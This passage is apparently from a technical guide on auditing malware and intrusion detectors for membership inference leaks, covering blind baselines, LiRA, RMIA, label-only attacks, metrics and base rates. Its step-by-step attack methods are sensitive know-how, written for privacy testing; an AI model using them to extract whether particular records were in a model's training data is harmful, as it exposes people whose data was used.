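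An attack that does better on newer non-members is a warning sign. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, describe earlier experiments in which attacks on language models showed this pattern. A tester can check for it by running the attack separately on non-members from several periods.

The solution is to keep two test sets. With EMBER2024, a tester could hold out random files from the first 52 weeks for the membership test and use the last 12 weeks to measure detection. Both tests can then use the same trained detector.

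A vendor that has trained a product on all its older data has no matching non-members left. It can instead choose newer records that resemble the training data as closely as possible. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for language models, matches members and non-members on date range, text quality and wording. It also includes an unmatched version to show how much these differences matter.

Another option is to correct the scores. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) uses the available non-members to learn how an attack's score depends on a record's features. It then estimates what scores non-members resembling the training data would have received. This should work best when the old and new data overlap. If a malware family has disappeared, the newer files may provide little evidence of how the detector would have scored a file from that family that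 was not in its training data.

### Checking with a blind baseline

A blind baseline is a classifier that guesses membership from the records without querying the target detector. If it beats chance, members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to training, as they did in the hospital example.

Das and colleagues built blind baselines for eight datasets that researchers had used to test attacks on large language and image models. On every dataset, the baseline did at least slightly better than the best published attack. In one dataset, WikiMIA, the members were Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members were pages from 2023 or later. One rule classified a text as a member if it mentioned no date after 2022. At an attack false positive rate of 5%, this rule found 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier based on which words appeared in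 each text found 94.7%.

Matching members and non-members afterwards helped less than the designers had hoped. One dataset contained books from the same range of publication years, but Project Gutenberg, an online library, had added the non-members later, after changing the format of the text at the start of each file, including the endings of some web links. A blind baseline that used such details found 55.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the best published attack found 18.8%. In another dataset, the members and non-members were research papers from adjacent months, and both the blind baseline and the best attack found less than 3% of members. These datasets therefore cannot establish whether the attacks detect memorisation.

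*FiMMIA* (2025) applied simple classifiers to more recent text and image benchmarks and found that most still had severe differences between members and non-members. The exception was LAION-MI, a set of captioned images that seemed mostly unaffected. Yet Das and colleagues had identified 8.9% of its members at a 1% false positive rate, partly by looking for unusual characters in the captions. The two findings are compatible because *FiMMIA* measured average performance, while Das and colleagues looked for a small group that was easy to recognise. A blind check should therefore report both average performance and the result at a low false positive rate.

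For an intrusion or malware detector, the check could run as follows:

1. Take the evaluation members and non-members, with the features and labels that the attacker would have.
2. Train a classifier, such as boosted decision trees, on 80% of them to predict membership, and test it on the other 20%. Repeat this five times so that every record is tested once.
3. Keep linked records together in these divisions. Otherwise the classifier may recognise a host it has already seen instead of a general difference between the groups.
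4. Compare the area under the curve with 0.5, and compare the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate with the 1% expected from guessing.
5. Train a second detector on entirely different records, such as the auxiliary data, and run the real attack on it with the same evaluation records.

The third step can make a large difference. On a dataset of book excerpts, Das and colleagues got an area under the curve of 0.914, which fell to 0.803 when they kept each author's books together. The last step adapts a method from *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The second detector's training data includes none of the evaluation records, so any success against it must come from differences between the groups, and only the extra accuracy against the real target is evidence of a leak.

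A blind baseline can also expose mistakes made after a sound split. Developers often keep only some of the benign records or limit the number from each attack family. In Zaro's main experiment, such limits made attacks 34% of the training data and 27% of the test data. These sets were fine for measuring detection, but in a membership test, a tester could gain an advantage of 0.07 by calling every attack record a member. The tester should apply the same filters and sampling rates to both groups.

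Duplicates or linked records may be present even when a classifier that sees only the records scores near 50%. If copies are split at random between members and non-members, the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, even if every non-member has a duplicate in the training data. Testers therefore still need to compare hashes and check which hosts, sessions and families the two groups share.

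## How the attacks are run, from a simple rule to likelihood ratios

Attacks differ mainly in how they calculate a record's membership score. The fastest attack uses only the detector's verdict, while the slowest ones need dozens or hundreds of extra models. Testers should start with the fast attacks, which take minutes and can catch severe leaks. However, a detector that resists them may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

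### The correctness rule

A detector usually makes fewer mistakes on the records in its training set than on other records. In the simplest attack, the attacker therefore classes a record as a member if the detector classifies it correctly, and as a non-member otherwise. The attacker needs the record, its correct label and one query to the detector.

Two numbers that most developers already have determine how well this works. The attack labels a member correctly whenever the detector does, so the attack true positive rate equals the detector's accuracy on its training data, *A*train. In the same way, the attack false positive rate equals its accuracy on held-out data, *A*out, and the attack is right about the other 1 − *A*out of non-members. Averaging the two groups gives

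balanced attack accuracy = ½ [*A*train + (1 − *A*out)] = ½ + ½ (*A*train − *A*out).

For a detector that is 99.5% accurate on training data and 98.7% accurate on held-out data, this attack is 50.4% accurate, barely better than random guessing.

The answer "member" is almost useless here, because the attack gives it for 98.7% of non-members. The answer "non-member", which the attack gives when the detector misclassifies a record, is slightly more informative. The detector misclassifies 0.5% of members and 1.3% of non-members, so if the two groups are equally large, about 72% of misclassified records are non-members.

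The overall figures can hide a larger leak in a rare class. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 98% of the botnet flows in its training data but only 70% of held-out ones. The rule's balanced accuracy on botnet flows is then 64%. But if botnet flows make up 0.5% of all records, they add only 0.14 percentage points to the overall accuracy gap. Testers should therefore compute the gap separately for each type of attack or malware family that has enough records.

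### A threshold on the loss

If the detector returns a score, the attacker can use the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the detector gives the correct label. The membership score is the loss with its sign reversed:

score = log *p*, and the record is a "member" if log *p* > τ.

Yeom and colleagues set the threshold τ using the average loss on the training set, which an outsider would not know. An outsider with auxiliary data can instead query the detector with 40,000 records known to be non-members and use the score that only 400 of them exceed as the threshold. If those records come from the same source as the evaluation records, the attack's false positive rate should be close to 1%.

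This attack is weak on easy records, such as common types of flow, which get a loss near zero whether or not the detector trained on them. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on an image classifier that was 92% accurate on new images, and it was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should be most likely, it was right only 48% of the time, so a low loss was no evidence that an image was in the training set. A high loss was good evidence that an image was not in the set, since the attack was always right about the 1% with the highest loss.

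### Shadow models with an attack classifier

Shokri and colleagues replaced the hand-made rule with one learned from shadow models, whose members the attacker knows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Divide the auxiliary data into several parts, and split each part into an "in" half and an "out" half.
2. Train one shadow model on each "in" half, using the target's algorithm and settings as far as the attacker knows them.
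3. Query each shadow model with both of its halves. Save each output with the record's correct label and the word "in" or "out".
4. For each class, train an attack classifier to predict "in" or "out" from the output.
5. Query the target with the record in question, and give the output to the attack classifier for that record's class.

The membership score is the attack classifier's confidence that a sample was in the training data. This attack can detect patterns that a single threshold misses, such as how a model with many classes divides probability among the wrong classes. When Wang and colleagues gave the attack classifier only the highest of an image model's ten outputs, it found a noticeably different set of members than when they gave it the top three.

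A two-class detector's output has no such pattern, because *p* determines all of it. The attack classifiers therefore usually learn little more than one threshold for malicious records and another for benign ones. They also share the main weakness of the loss threshold, because they compare the detector's output on a record with its outputs on others of the same class, rather than with the output a detector would give that record if it were not in the training data.

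### Allowing for how hard each record is

A simple correction is to train a shadow model without the record and subtract:

score = loss on the shadow model − loss on the target.

The malicious file in the earlier example has a loss of 0.01 on the target and 0.22 on the shadow model, so its score is 0.21. An easy file with a loss of 0.01 on both models scores zero. This calibrated loss attack needs only one shadow model, though averaging over several makes the score steadier. But the attack ignores how much the loss varies between models. A score of 0.21 is strong evidence of membership if the file's loss is nearly the same on every shadow model, but weak evidence if it varies widely.

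Another method, quantile regression, needs no shadow models. The attacker trains a model on non-members to predict, from a record's features, the score that only a chosen share of similar non-members would exceed. That score becomes the threshold for that record. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, warn that the method may do poorly where few comparable records exist, which is often where the risk is greatest. For a malware detector, such records would include files from very small families.

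### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), by Carlini and colleagues, uses both the average and the spread. It estimates how the target would score a record with and without training on it, and then checks which of the two fits the score it actually gives. With the 40/40/20 split, a tester could run it like this:

1. Combine the 40,000 auxiliary records with the 40,000 evaluation records, without revealing which of the latter are members.
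2. Train, say, 64 shadow models, each on a random half of these 80,000 records, so that every record is in the training sets of exactly 32 of them.
3. For each record and shadow model, convert the probability *p* of the correct label to log-odds, φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. For each record, calculate the mean and standard deviation of φ over the 32 models trained with it (μin, σin) and the 32 trained without it (μout, σout).
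5. Query the target detector, and convert its output for the record to log-odds in the same way.
6. Divide the height of the "in" bell curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.

Using the evaluation records in the second step doesn't reveal which of them are members, because the attacker treats members and non-members alike. It also gives each shadow model 40,000 training records, the same number as the target. The attack converts probabilities to log-odds because raw probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, while log-odds roughly follow the bell curve that the attack assumes.

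The ratio is

Λ = (σout / σin) × exp[(φ − μout)² / (2σout²) − (φ − μin)² / (2σin²)].

Suppose the target gives a malicious file log-odds of 4.0, which is a probability of 98.2%. The shadow models trained with the file have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Those trained without it have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Then

Λ = (0.8 / 0.5) × exp[1.8² / (2 × 0.8²) − 0.2² / (2 × 0.5²)] = 1.6 × exp(2.53 − 0.08) ≈ 18.6.

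A score of 4.0 is about 18.6 times as likely if the file was in the training set as if it was not. The probability that the file is a member also depends on the base rate.

Suppose another file also gets a score of 4.0, but its shadow scores average 4.0 with the file in the training data and 3.9 without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its ratio is only 1.02. The loss attack would treat the two files identically, although only the first file's score is much evidence about membership.

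Carlini and colleagues compared these attacks on the same kind of image classifier, using 256 shadow models where an attack needed them:

| Attack | Balanced attack accuracy | Members found at an attack false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with attack classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Calibrated loss | 59.1% | 1.3% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The first three attacks have nearly the same average accuracy, but allowing for each record's difficulty makes a large difference when the attack must avoid false positives. LiRA's figure comes from querying the target with 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image, because the target had trained on such copies. With one query per image, LiRA found 5.6% of members. Flow records and file features have no obvious equivalent of a mirrored copy, so testers will normally have one query per record.

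LiRA's main weakness is the time it takes to train its shadow models. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one of their small image models, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. They found diminishing returns beyond 64 shadow models. With fewer than 64, the attack worked better when they estimated one standard deviation for all "in" scores and another for all "out" scores, rather than separate ones for each record.

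An offline version of the attack takes less computation because it trains only models without the record. It then measures how unusual the target's score would be among them. In the worked example, only about 1.2% of such models would give a score of 4.0 or more. Published results disagree on how well the offline version works. Carlini and colleagues found at most 20% fewer members with it than with the full attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code and got much weaker results. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues later found 3.3% of members with the offline version and 10.3% with the full one. The offline version saves work for an attacker who receives new records every day, but the full version is the better choice for a tester, who has one fixed set of evaluation records and can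 use the same shadow models for all of them.

### RMIA, a cheaper relative

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) to work with very few shadow models. It compares the record in question, *x*, with many other records, *z*, from the same population. For each record, it first calculates how much more probability the target gives the correct label than shadow models do on average:

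*r*(*x*) = *p*target(*x*) / *p*average(*x*).

The membership score is the share of comparison records *z* for which *r*(*x*) / *r*(*z*) ≥ γ, where the attacker chooses γ ≥ 1. Suppose the target gives the correct label of *x* a probability of 0.98 and the shadow average is 0.90, so *r*(*x*) is about 1.09. With γ = 1, if *r*(*x*) is at least as large as *r*(*z*) for 1,900 of 2,000 comparison records, the score is 0.95. At this γ, calling every record with a score of at least 0.95 a member should give an attack false positive rate of about 5%.

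The average should cover equal numbers of shadow models trained with and without *x*. To save work, an attacker can use only models trained without *x* and scale up the average, since training on a record usually raises the probability a model assigns to it. RMIA needs fewer models than LiRA because it estimates only an average for each record, not a standard deviation. It also needs enough comparison records. In an experiment on image classifiers, 2,500 worked nearly as well as 25,000, but 250 did noticeably worse.

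With a single shadow model, RMIA had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.686 on image classifiers, while offline LiRA had 0.532, close to guessing. With 254 shadow models, the full versions of both attacks had nearly the same AUC, about 0.72. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA found 4.3% of members and LiRA found 3.4%, but results varied enough between target models that this difference is not decisive.

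Researchers still disagree about which attack is strongest. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues rank LiRA first in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025). Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also chose it as their benchmark, citing studies in which newer attacks did not beat it when the attacker had more than 128 shadow models. The evidence favours RMIA for a tester who can train only a few shadow models. With 64 or more, there is little reason to choose between the two attacks, because both can use the same shadow models.

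RMIA's threshold γ needs careful setting when the detector is very accurate. If the shadow models give a record an average probability of 0.99, *r*(*x*) cannot exceed 1.01, however strongly the target has memorised the record. With γ set to 2, almost no comparison would pass. Testers should try values of γ close to 1 and use auxiliary data to choose among them.

### Attacks that see only verdicts

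The correctness rule works without scores, but it treats all correctly classified records the same. A more refined attack queries the detector with slightly changed copies of a record and counts how often the verdict stays correct. Training tends to push the boundary between classes away from the training records, so the verdict on a member should stay correct through more changes. Wang and colleagues describe a version for images in which the attacker shifts each picture in several directions and uses a shadow model to help train an attack classifier to recognise the pattern of verdicts that members produce.

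For a flow, the attacker might change the duration, byte counts and gaps between packets by 1%, then 2%, then 5%, and note when the detector's verdict changes. A developer can feed these altered records directly into the detector. An outsider would have to produce real traffic with those properties or, for a malware detector, alter a program without breaking it, and might be blocked after a few attempts.

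Decision trees add a further difficulty because their output changes only when a feature crosses a split point, so many small changes will have no effect. The attacker would need larger steps, and the distance to the nearest point where the prediction flips would depend partly on where the splits fall.

These attacks generally need many queries per record and may rarely identify a member with confidence. Carlini and colleagues noted that label-only attacks could match shadow-model attacks on balanced accuracy, but left open whether they work at low false positive rates. When Wang and colleagues kept only the records that every run of an attack labeled as members, precision rose above 95% for LiRA and for two attacks based on loss, but did not rise comparably for the attack on shifted images.

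### What changes for a security detector

Most research on these attacks uses neural networks that sort images into 10 or 100 classes. A typical detector sorts tabular records into two classes, classifies nearly all of its test records correctly, and may consist of boosted trees. LiRA and RMIA still run on such detectors because they need only the probability of the correct label, but some details change.

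Boosted-tree programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM normally add up the trees' outputs to get log-odds, then convert these to a probability. For a two-class detector, a tester can use the raw sum as φ, with its sign reversed for benign records, which avoids rounding errors when the probability is very close to 1. A random forest averages its trees, so it can return a probability of exactly 0 or 1, for which the log-odds are infinite. The tester must then limit the probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. With 100 fully grown trees, the forest's probabilities may also move in steps of 0.01, which LiRA's bell curve fits poorly.

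Small malware families can also violate the bell-curve assumption. If a family has five files, about one in 16 of the shadow models trained without a given file will also lack the other four. Those models may classify the file as benign while the rest confidently classify it as malicious, so the "out" scores form two clusters instead of one. Plotting the scores of a few rare files will show whether this happens. If it does, a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, such as RMIA, may be a useful check.

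The attacks are weaker against highly accurate models. Of the models that Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested, the closest to a very accurate detector was a traffic-sign classifier, with 99.3% accuracy on training images and 98.7% on new ones. Against it, LiRA had an AUC of 0.531 and found 0.27% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Using a single standard deviation for all records raised the share of members found to 0.32%, even with 256 shadow models. The gain is small, but it suggests that very accurate detectors should be tested with both versions of LiRA.

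Dodd and colleagues point out that near-duplicates in the training set weaken the signal further. When a record has near-duplicates there, LiRA's "in" and "out" curves for it almost coincide, so the ratio stays near 1.

Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, provide the most direct evidence on trees. They ran LiRA with 100 shadow models against decision trees, random forests and XGBoost on six two-class datasets, mostly of medical records. Of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, algorithm and settings, LiRA found a statistically significant number of members in only 451 at the looser of two low false positive rates, and in 97 at the stricter one.

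The other models may still have been vulnerable. One dataset had only 583 patients, and after a three-way split there would be too few non-members to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the researchers compared the share of members among the records that LiRA ranked highest and lowest, the difference was significant in nearly every case. With small samples, this comparison can reveal a leak that measuring attack success at a very low false positive rate would miss.

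The settings that raised the risk were similar across datasets. Deeper trees, more trees and smaller minimum leaf sizes all made attacks more successful. Preen and Smith used one dataset to derive simple rules for predicting which settings would be in the riskiest fifth. For XGBoost, the rules were right about 94% of the time on the other five datasets, compared with 80% for always answering "not in the riskiest fifth".

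They also tested checks that need no attack, such as whether any output is shared by very few training records. A leaf with one training record is an obvious example. Models that failed all the checks were almost always vulnerable to LiRA, but many that passed were vulnerable too, so passing does not show that a detector is safe.

Dodd and colleagues offer a similar shortcut for models with a loss. They used only the training and held-out losses to predict the share of members LiRA would find at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points on image classifiers. That error is too large to be useful when LiRA finds less than 1% of members, as it did on the traffic signs. The method could help a developer pick out the worst of many candidate detectors, but Dodd and colleagues did not test it on trees.

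### Setting the threshold

The threshold must never come from the evaluation records, and Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues show how far breaking this rule can distort a result. They first set LiRA's threshold using the target's own members and non-members, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, so even one false positive would have exceeded that rate, and the threshold had to lie above every non-member's score. This guaranteed perfect precision, because the attack could not call any non-member a member.

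An attacker has two legitimate ways to set the threshold. The first uses only shadow models. The attacker treats each shadow model in turn as the target and uses its known members to find the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate. The attacker then applies the median of these thresholds to the real target. This can fail if the real target's scores are distributed differently from the shadow models' scores. In the researchers' tests, thresholds varied much more at a false positive rate of 0.001% than at 0.1%.

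The second way is to query the real target with the auxiliary records, which are known non-members, and use their scores, as described above for the loss. This also works for LiRA if the auxiliary and evaluation records come from the same pool and the attacker puts both through the same steps. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker sorts the 40,000 auxiliary scores and sets the threshold just below the 40th highest, but 40,000 records are too few to set a threshold for a rate of 0.001%.

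A threshold set with auxiliary data from another network may be too low or too high for the evaluation records. The tester should keep it anyway, since a real attacker would face the same problem, and report both the intended and the actual false positive rate. The tester should likewise keep every other choice made with the auxiliary data, including γ in RMIA, the type of standard deviation in LiRA and the settings of an attack classifier.

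### How far the attacks agree

Two attacks with similar success rates often pick out different members. Wang and colleagues compared seven attacks on image and tabular data, running each six times with different random seeds. At a false positive rate of 10%, two runs of the same attack typically shared less than 40% of the members that either one found. The exception was the loss threshold attack, which involves no randomness and so finds the same members every time. When the researchers counted only the members that all six runs of an attack had found, any two attacks generally shared less than 10% of their combined members.

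Part of this disagreement is due to chance. At a false positive rate of 10%, random guessing correctly labels 10% of members, and only about 5% of the members found by either of two random guessers would be found by both. But overlap fell further at lower false positive rates, where correct guesses by chance should be rarer. Out of 15,000 members, most attacks consistently found fewer than 50 at a false positive rate of 1% and fewer than 10 at 0.1%.

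Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues ran LiRA 12 times and also found that different runs flagged different records. However, about 70% of the records that ranked in the top 1% in one run but not in another were still in the top 3% of the other run. So if one run does not flag a record, that is only weak evidence that the record is safe.

Wang and colleagues suggest combining attacks. In one version, a record counts as a member if at least one of four attacks classifies it as a member in most of its six runs. On an image classifier, this found 5.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best single run found 1.0%. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they set the thresholds using the true membership labels. A tester who combines attacks should set the final false positive rate for the combination on auxiliary data, since each added attack adds false positives of its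 own.

Combining attacks can take little extra computation. LiRA and a related attack in the study used the same 20 shadow models, and together they found about twice as many members as either did alone. A tester who saves every shadow model's output for every record, and notes which records each model trained on, can run the calibrated loss attack, LiRA and RMIA as short calculations on the same table.

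### Tools

SACRO-ML is the most convenient starting point for many tree-based detectors. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool, which was built for secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data and staff must check a model before it leaves. It runs LiRA on models that follow the conventions of the Python library scikit-learn. These include XGBoost's classifier and should include LightGBM's. It also accepts saved predictions, so a developer can test a detector written in another language.

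SACRO-ML also includes a "worst-case" attack, which trains a classifier (a random forest by default) on the target's own outputs for known members and non-members. An ordinary outsider could not do this, so the result estimates what a better-informed attacker might achieve and should be reported separately from LiRA's. The package can also warn about risky settings before training, such as scikit-learn's default of allowing tree leaves with a single record.

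Zarifzadeh and colleagues published their RMIA code in the ML Privacy Meter repository, which also contains two earlier attacks. One compares the target model's probability for a record with its probabilities for other records, and the other compares it with shadow models' probabilities for the same record. Carlini and colleagues published their LiRA code in the repository of TensorFlow Privacy, a library for training and testing private models.

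The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers the simpler attacks, including the correctness rule, an attack classifier that works on the target's outputs or losses, and a label-only attack that measures how much a record must be altered before the target's verdict changes. The attack classifier must be trained on examples of known members and non-members. For a realistic test, those examples should come from shadow models trained on auxiliary data, because taking them from the target's own training set would simulate an insider.

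## How to read the attack's success rate

Testers sum up an attack's guesses in several ways, and the same detector can look safe by one measure and exposed by another.

A tester might run two attacks, A and B, on the same 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attack A flags 5,500 members and 4,500 non-members as members. Attack B flags only 1,010 members and 10 non-members. Both are right about 11,000 of the 20,000 records, or 55%, because the score also counts the non-members that each attack correctly leaves unflagged, which number 5,500 for A and 9,990 for B.

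| Measure | Question it answers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | What share of all guesses are right? | 55% | 55% |
| Balanced attack accuracy | What share are right if members and non-members count equally? | 55% | 55% |
| Advantage | How much more often does the attack flag a member than a non-member? | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | How often does a random member score higher than a random non-member? | 0.55 | 0.55 |
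| Precision | What share of the flagged records are members? | 55% | 99% |
| Attack true positive rate at an attack false positive rate of 0.1% | What share of members can the attack find if it may flag only one non-member in 1,000? | 0.12% | 10.1% |

The curve in AUC plots the attack true positive rate against the attack false positive rate at every threshold. A and B output only yes or no, so many records tie, and a tie between a member and a non-member counts as half a correct ranking. Because A doesn't rank the records it flags, the tester would have to discard flags at random to cut its false positives from 4,500 to 10, which would leave only about 12 correctly flagged members.

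Raw and balanced accuracy agree here only because the two groups are the same size. If one record in 100 were a member, an attack that labeled every record "non-member" would have a raw accuracy of 99% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ × advantage, so the two measures give the same information on different scales. Some testers report the highest advantage across all thresholds. With this many records, random scores would give a maximum of about 0.009 on average, so a tiny positive value is not evidence of a leak.

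Carlini and colleagues object that accuracy gives false positives and missed members the same weight, although an attacker often cares far more about one than the other. AUC has the further fault of averaging over thresholds that no attacker would use. On their image classifier, the loss threshold attack was 60% accurate but did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that a simple threshold attack had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (0.60 against 0.56) but identified only about a thirtieth as many members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

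Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low rates visible. The tester should choose the false positive rate before running the attack.

### What the base rate does to precision

B's precision of 99% holds only when half of the records are members. An attacker outside the laboratory may have many candidates, few of which are members. With 100,000 candidate files, of which 1,000 are members, A would flag 550 members and 44,550 non-members, so only 1.2% of its flags would be correct. B would flag 101 members and 99 non-members, so about half of its flags would be correct.

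In general, if π is the base rate,

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates. The odds form is easier to use: multiply the odds of membership before the attack by TPR/FPR to get the odds after a flag. The ratio is 1.2 for A and 101 for B. To reach a precision of 95%, an attack needs a ratio of 19 at a base rate of 50%, 171 at 10% and 1,881 at 1%.

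The probability of membership implied by a LiRA likelihood ratio also depends on the base rate. The malicious file with a ratio of 18.6 in the earlier example has a 95% probability of being a member if the base rate is 50%, but only 16% if the base rate is 1%.

The right base rate depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who tests flows picked at random from the internet would start from a base rate far below 1%. A former employee who saw the antivirus program upload an in-house file might reasonably start near 50%. Since the tester can't know what the attacker knows, it is sensible to report precision at several base rates, as Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues do with 1%, 10% and 50%.

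### Sampling error

Attack B's false positive rate comes from only 10 mistakes in 10,000 cases, so its exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The interval for its true positive rate is much narrower in relative terms, from 9.5% to 10.7%. At a base rate of 1%, the uncertainty in the false positive rate alone means B's precision could be anywhere from about 36% to 68%.

As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no false positives among *n* non-members, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, or 0.03% here. An attack that found 50 of the 10,000 members with no false positives would have a measured precision of 100%. If its true false positive rate were 0.03%, its precision at a base rate of 1% would be 14%.

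Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth requires about 100 false positives, and therefore about 100,000 non-members. This calculation assumes that records are independent, so if flows are linked, the tester should compute the interval by resampling whole hosts. Retraining the detector adds variation that an interval from a single model cannot capture.

### Why a score near 50% proves little

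A balanced accuracy near 50% shows that one attack, with one set of auxiliary data, found no clear signal in one detector. A stronger attack, such as LiRA, might still find a signal.

More data might also help the attacker. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings, where the task is only to estimate an average, any successful attacker needs many more records from the population than the training set contained. It concludes that existing attacks may not use all the knowledge an attacker could have. An attacker with 40,000 such records could therefore fail against a detector trained on 40,000, while an attacker with many more succeeds.

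Average accuracy can also hide a few exposed records. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses about everyone else, which makes it 50.05% accurate. In a test on 20,000 records, luck alone can move accuracy by up to 0.7 percentage points either way, so nobody would notice the attack's 0.05-point advantage over guessing.

Even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate can miss such a leak. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a "name and shame" algorithm that outputs 1 if one particular record is in the training set and 0 otherwise. It fully exposes that record and protects all others. With 10,000 members, an attack that identified the record would have a true positive rate of 0.01%, and adding members would lower the rate further even though the record would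 be just as exposed.

An attack's overall success rate can hide a much higher risk to individual records. Aerni and colleagues measured LiRA's success on each image in a dataset, using 20,000 image classifiers that were each trained on a random half of it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical. In a detector's training data, the equivalents are probably flows with wrong labels and files unlike any others.

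Few testers can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues suggest planting a few hundred deliberately vulnerable records, called canaries, and measuring the attack on those alone. With 500 mislabelled images and 64 models, they closely reproduced the result for the most exposed image. The 500 most exposed real images gave only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. A malware tester could give random wrong labels to a few hundred files in a test copy of the detector. The result would estimate a worst case, and the vendor's real files may be less exposed.

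### Scoring one record at a time

Another way to find exposed records is to calculate an AUC for each one, comparing models trained with and without it, as Guépin and colleagues did. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, calculate it from the same four numbers that LiRA uses:

AUC = Φ[(μin − μout) / √(σin² + σout²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the two files in the earlier LiRA example, which both got a score of 4.0, this gives 0.96 and 0.56.

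Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the patients in each of seven medical datasets, which included scans, heart recordings and emergency department records. They scored each patient by that patient's most exposed record. In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly exposed, although the attack performed close to guessing overall. On a collection of skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more against the smallest network, but about one in ten did against a much larger one. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, appeared more than twice as often among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset.

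These scores are probably somewhat too high. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that models trained on halves of one pool share many records, so their scores vary less than those of models trained on fresh data, which makes "in" and "out" look easier to separate. If each model trains on a share *f* of the pool, a simple correction is to divide the measured variances by 1 − *f*. For halves, this lowers the first file's AUC from 0.96 to 0.88, and a measured 0.99 to 0.95. It overcorrects if part of the variation comes from random starting weights, which do not depend on the pool. After correction, a few records would still be badly exposed, but fewer than the raw scores suggest.

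Jälkö and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual practice of applying one threshold to all records' scores. With an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack may never wrongly flag many of the records but wrongly flag a few quite often. A particular customer therefore can't use the overall rate to judge how likely a false accusation is.

### Is this a real threat to privacy?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. In their review, an attack must meet five conditions at once to count as a genuine one:

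- **Disclosure:** The training data cover a whole population, people who look alike to the attacker share the same confidential details, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible.
- **Fit:** The target model's accuracy is at most 10 percentage points higher on training data than on new data.
- **Quality:** The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best published result.
- **Reliability:** The attack has a false positive rate near zero, and its flags are right at least 95% of the time at a base rate of 10%.
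- **Cost:** An attacker could afford it. The review rates any attack that trains two or more extra models as expensive.

The disclosure condition has been described as a paradox. Membership is no secret if the training data cover everyone, and otherwise a person can plausibly deny that a matching record reveals anything about them.

The review checked the other four conditions for 13 attacks, in 61 attack-dataset pairs. The attack was reliable in 16 pairs, the target model met the conditions on both fit and quality in seven, and no pair met all four conditions. LiRA was reliable on four of its five datasets, but it needed 32 to 256 extra models, and the image classifiers it attacked performed much worse than the best ones.

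That count is weaker evidence than it looks. In 24 pairings, the original papers lacked enough information to check for overfitting. Many of the other failures concern the models researchers chose to attack, so they don't show how well the attacks would work against better models.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested LiRA on an image classifier at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It found 10.3% of members at first, 2.7% after they added measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when they also started from a model pretrained on other images. The classifier's accuracy on new images rose at each step. They also tested shopping records, which are tabular like a detector's data but have 100 classes. There, measures against overfitting cut the share of members found from 4.5% to 0.8% but lowered accuracy by nearly two percentage points.

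With a threshold that an outsider could set, aimed at a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA's average precision on the image classifier at a base rate of 1% also fell, from 95% to 67%, and then to 49% with pretraining. The 67% figure overstates the attack's precision because it is an average across 256 models, a few of which had far more false positives than the rest. Of all the flags pooled from the 256 models, only about 6% are correct.

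Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues do not claim that moderate precision removes the risk, since an attacker can still investigate the examples that the attack flags.

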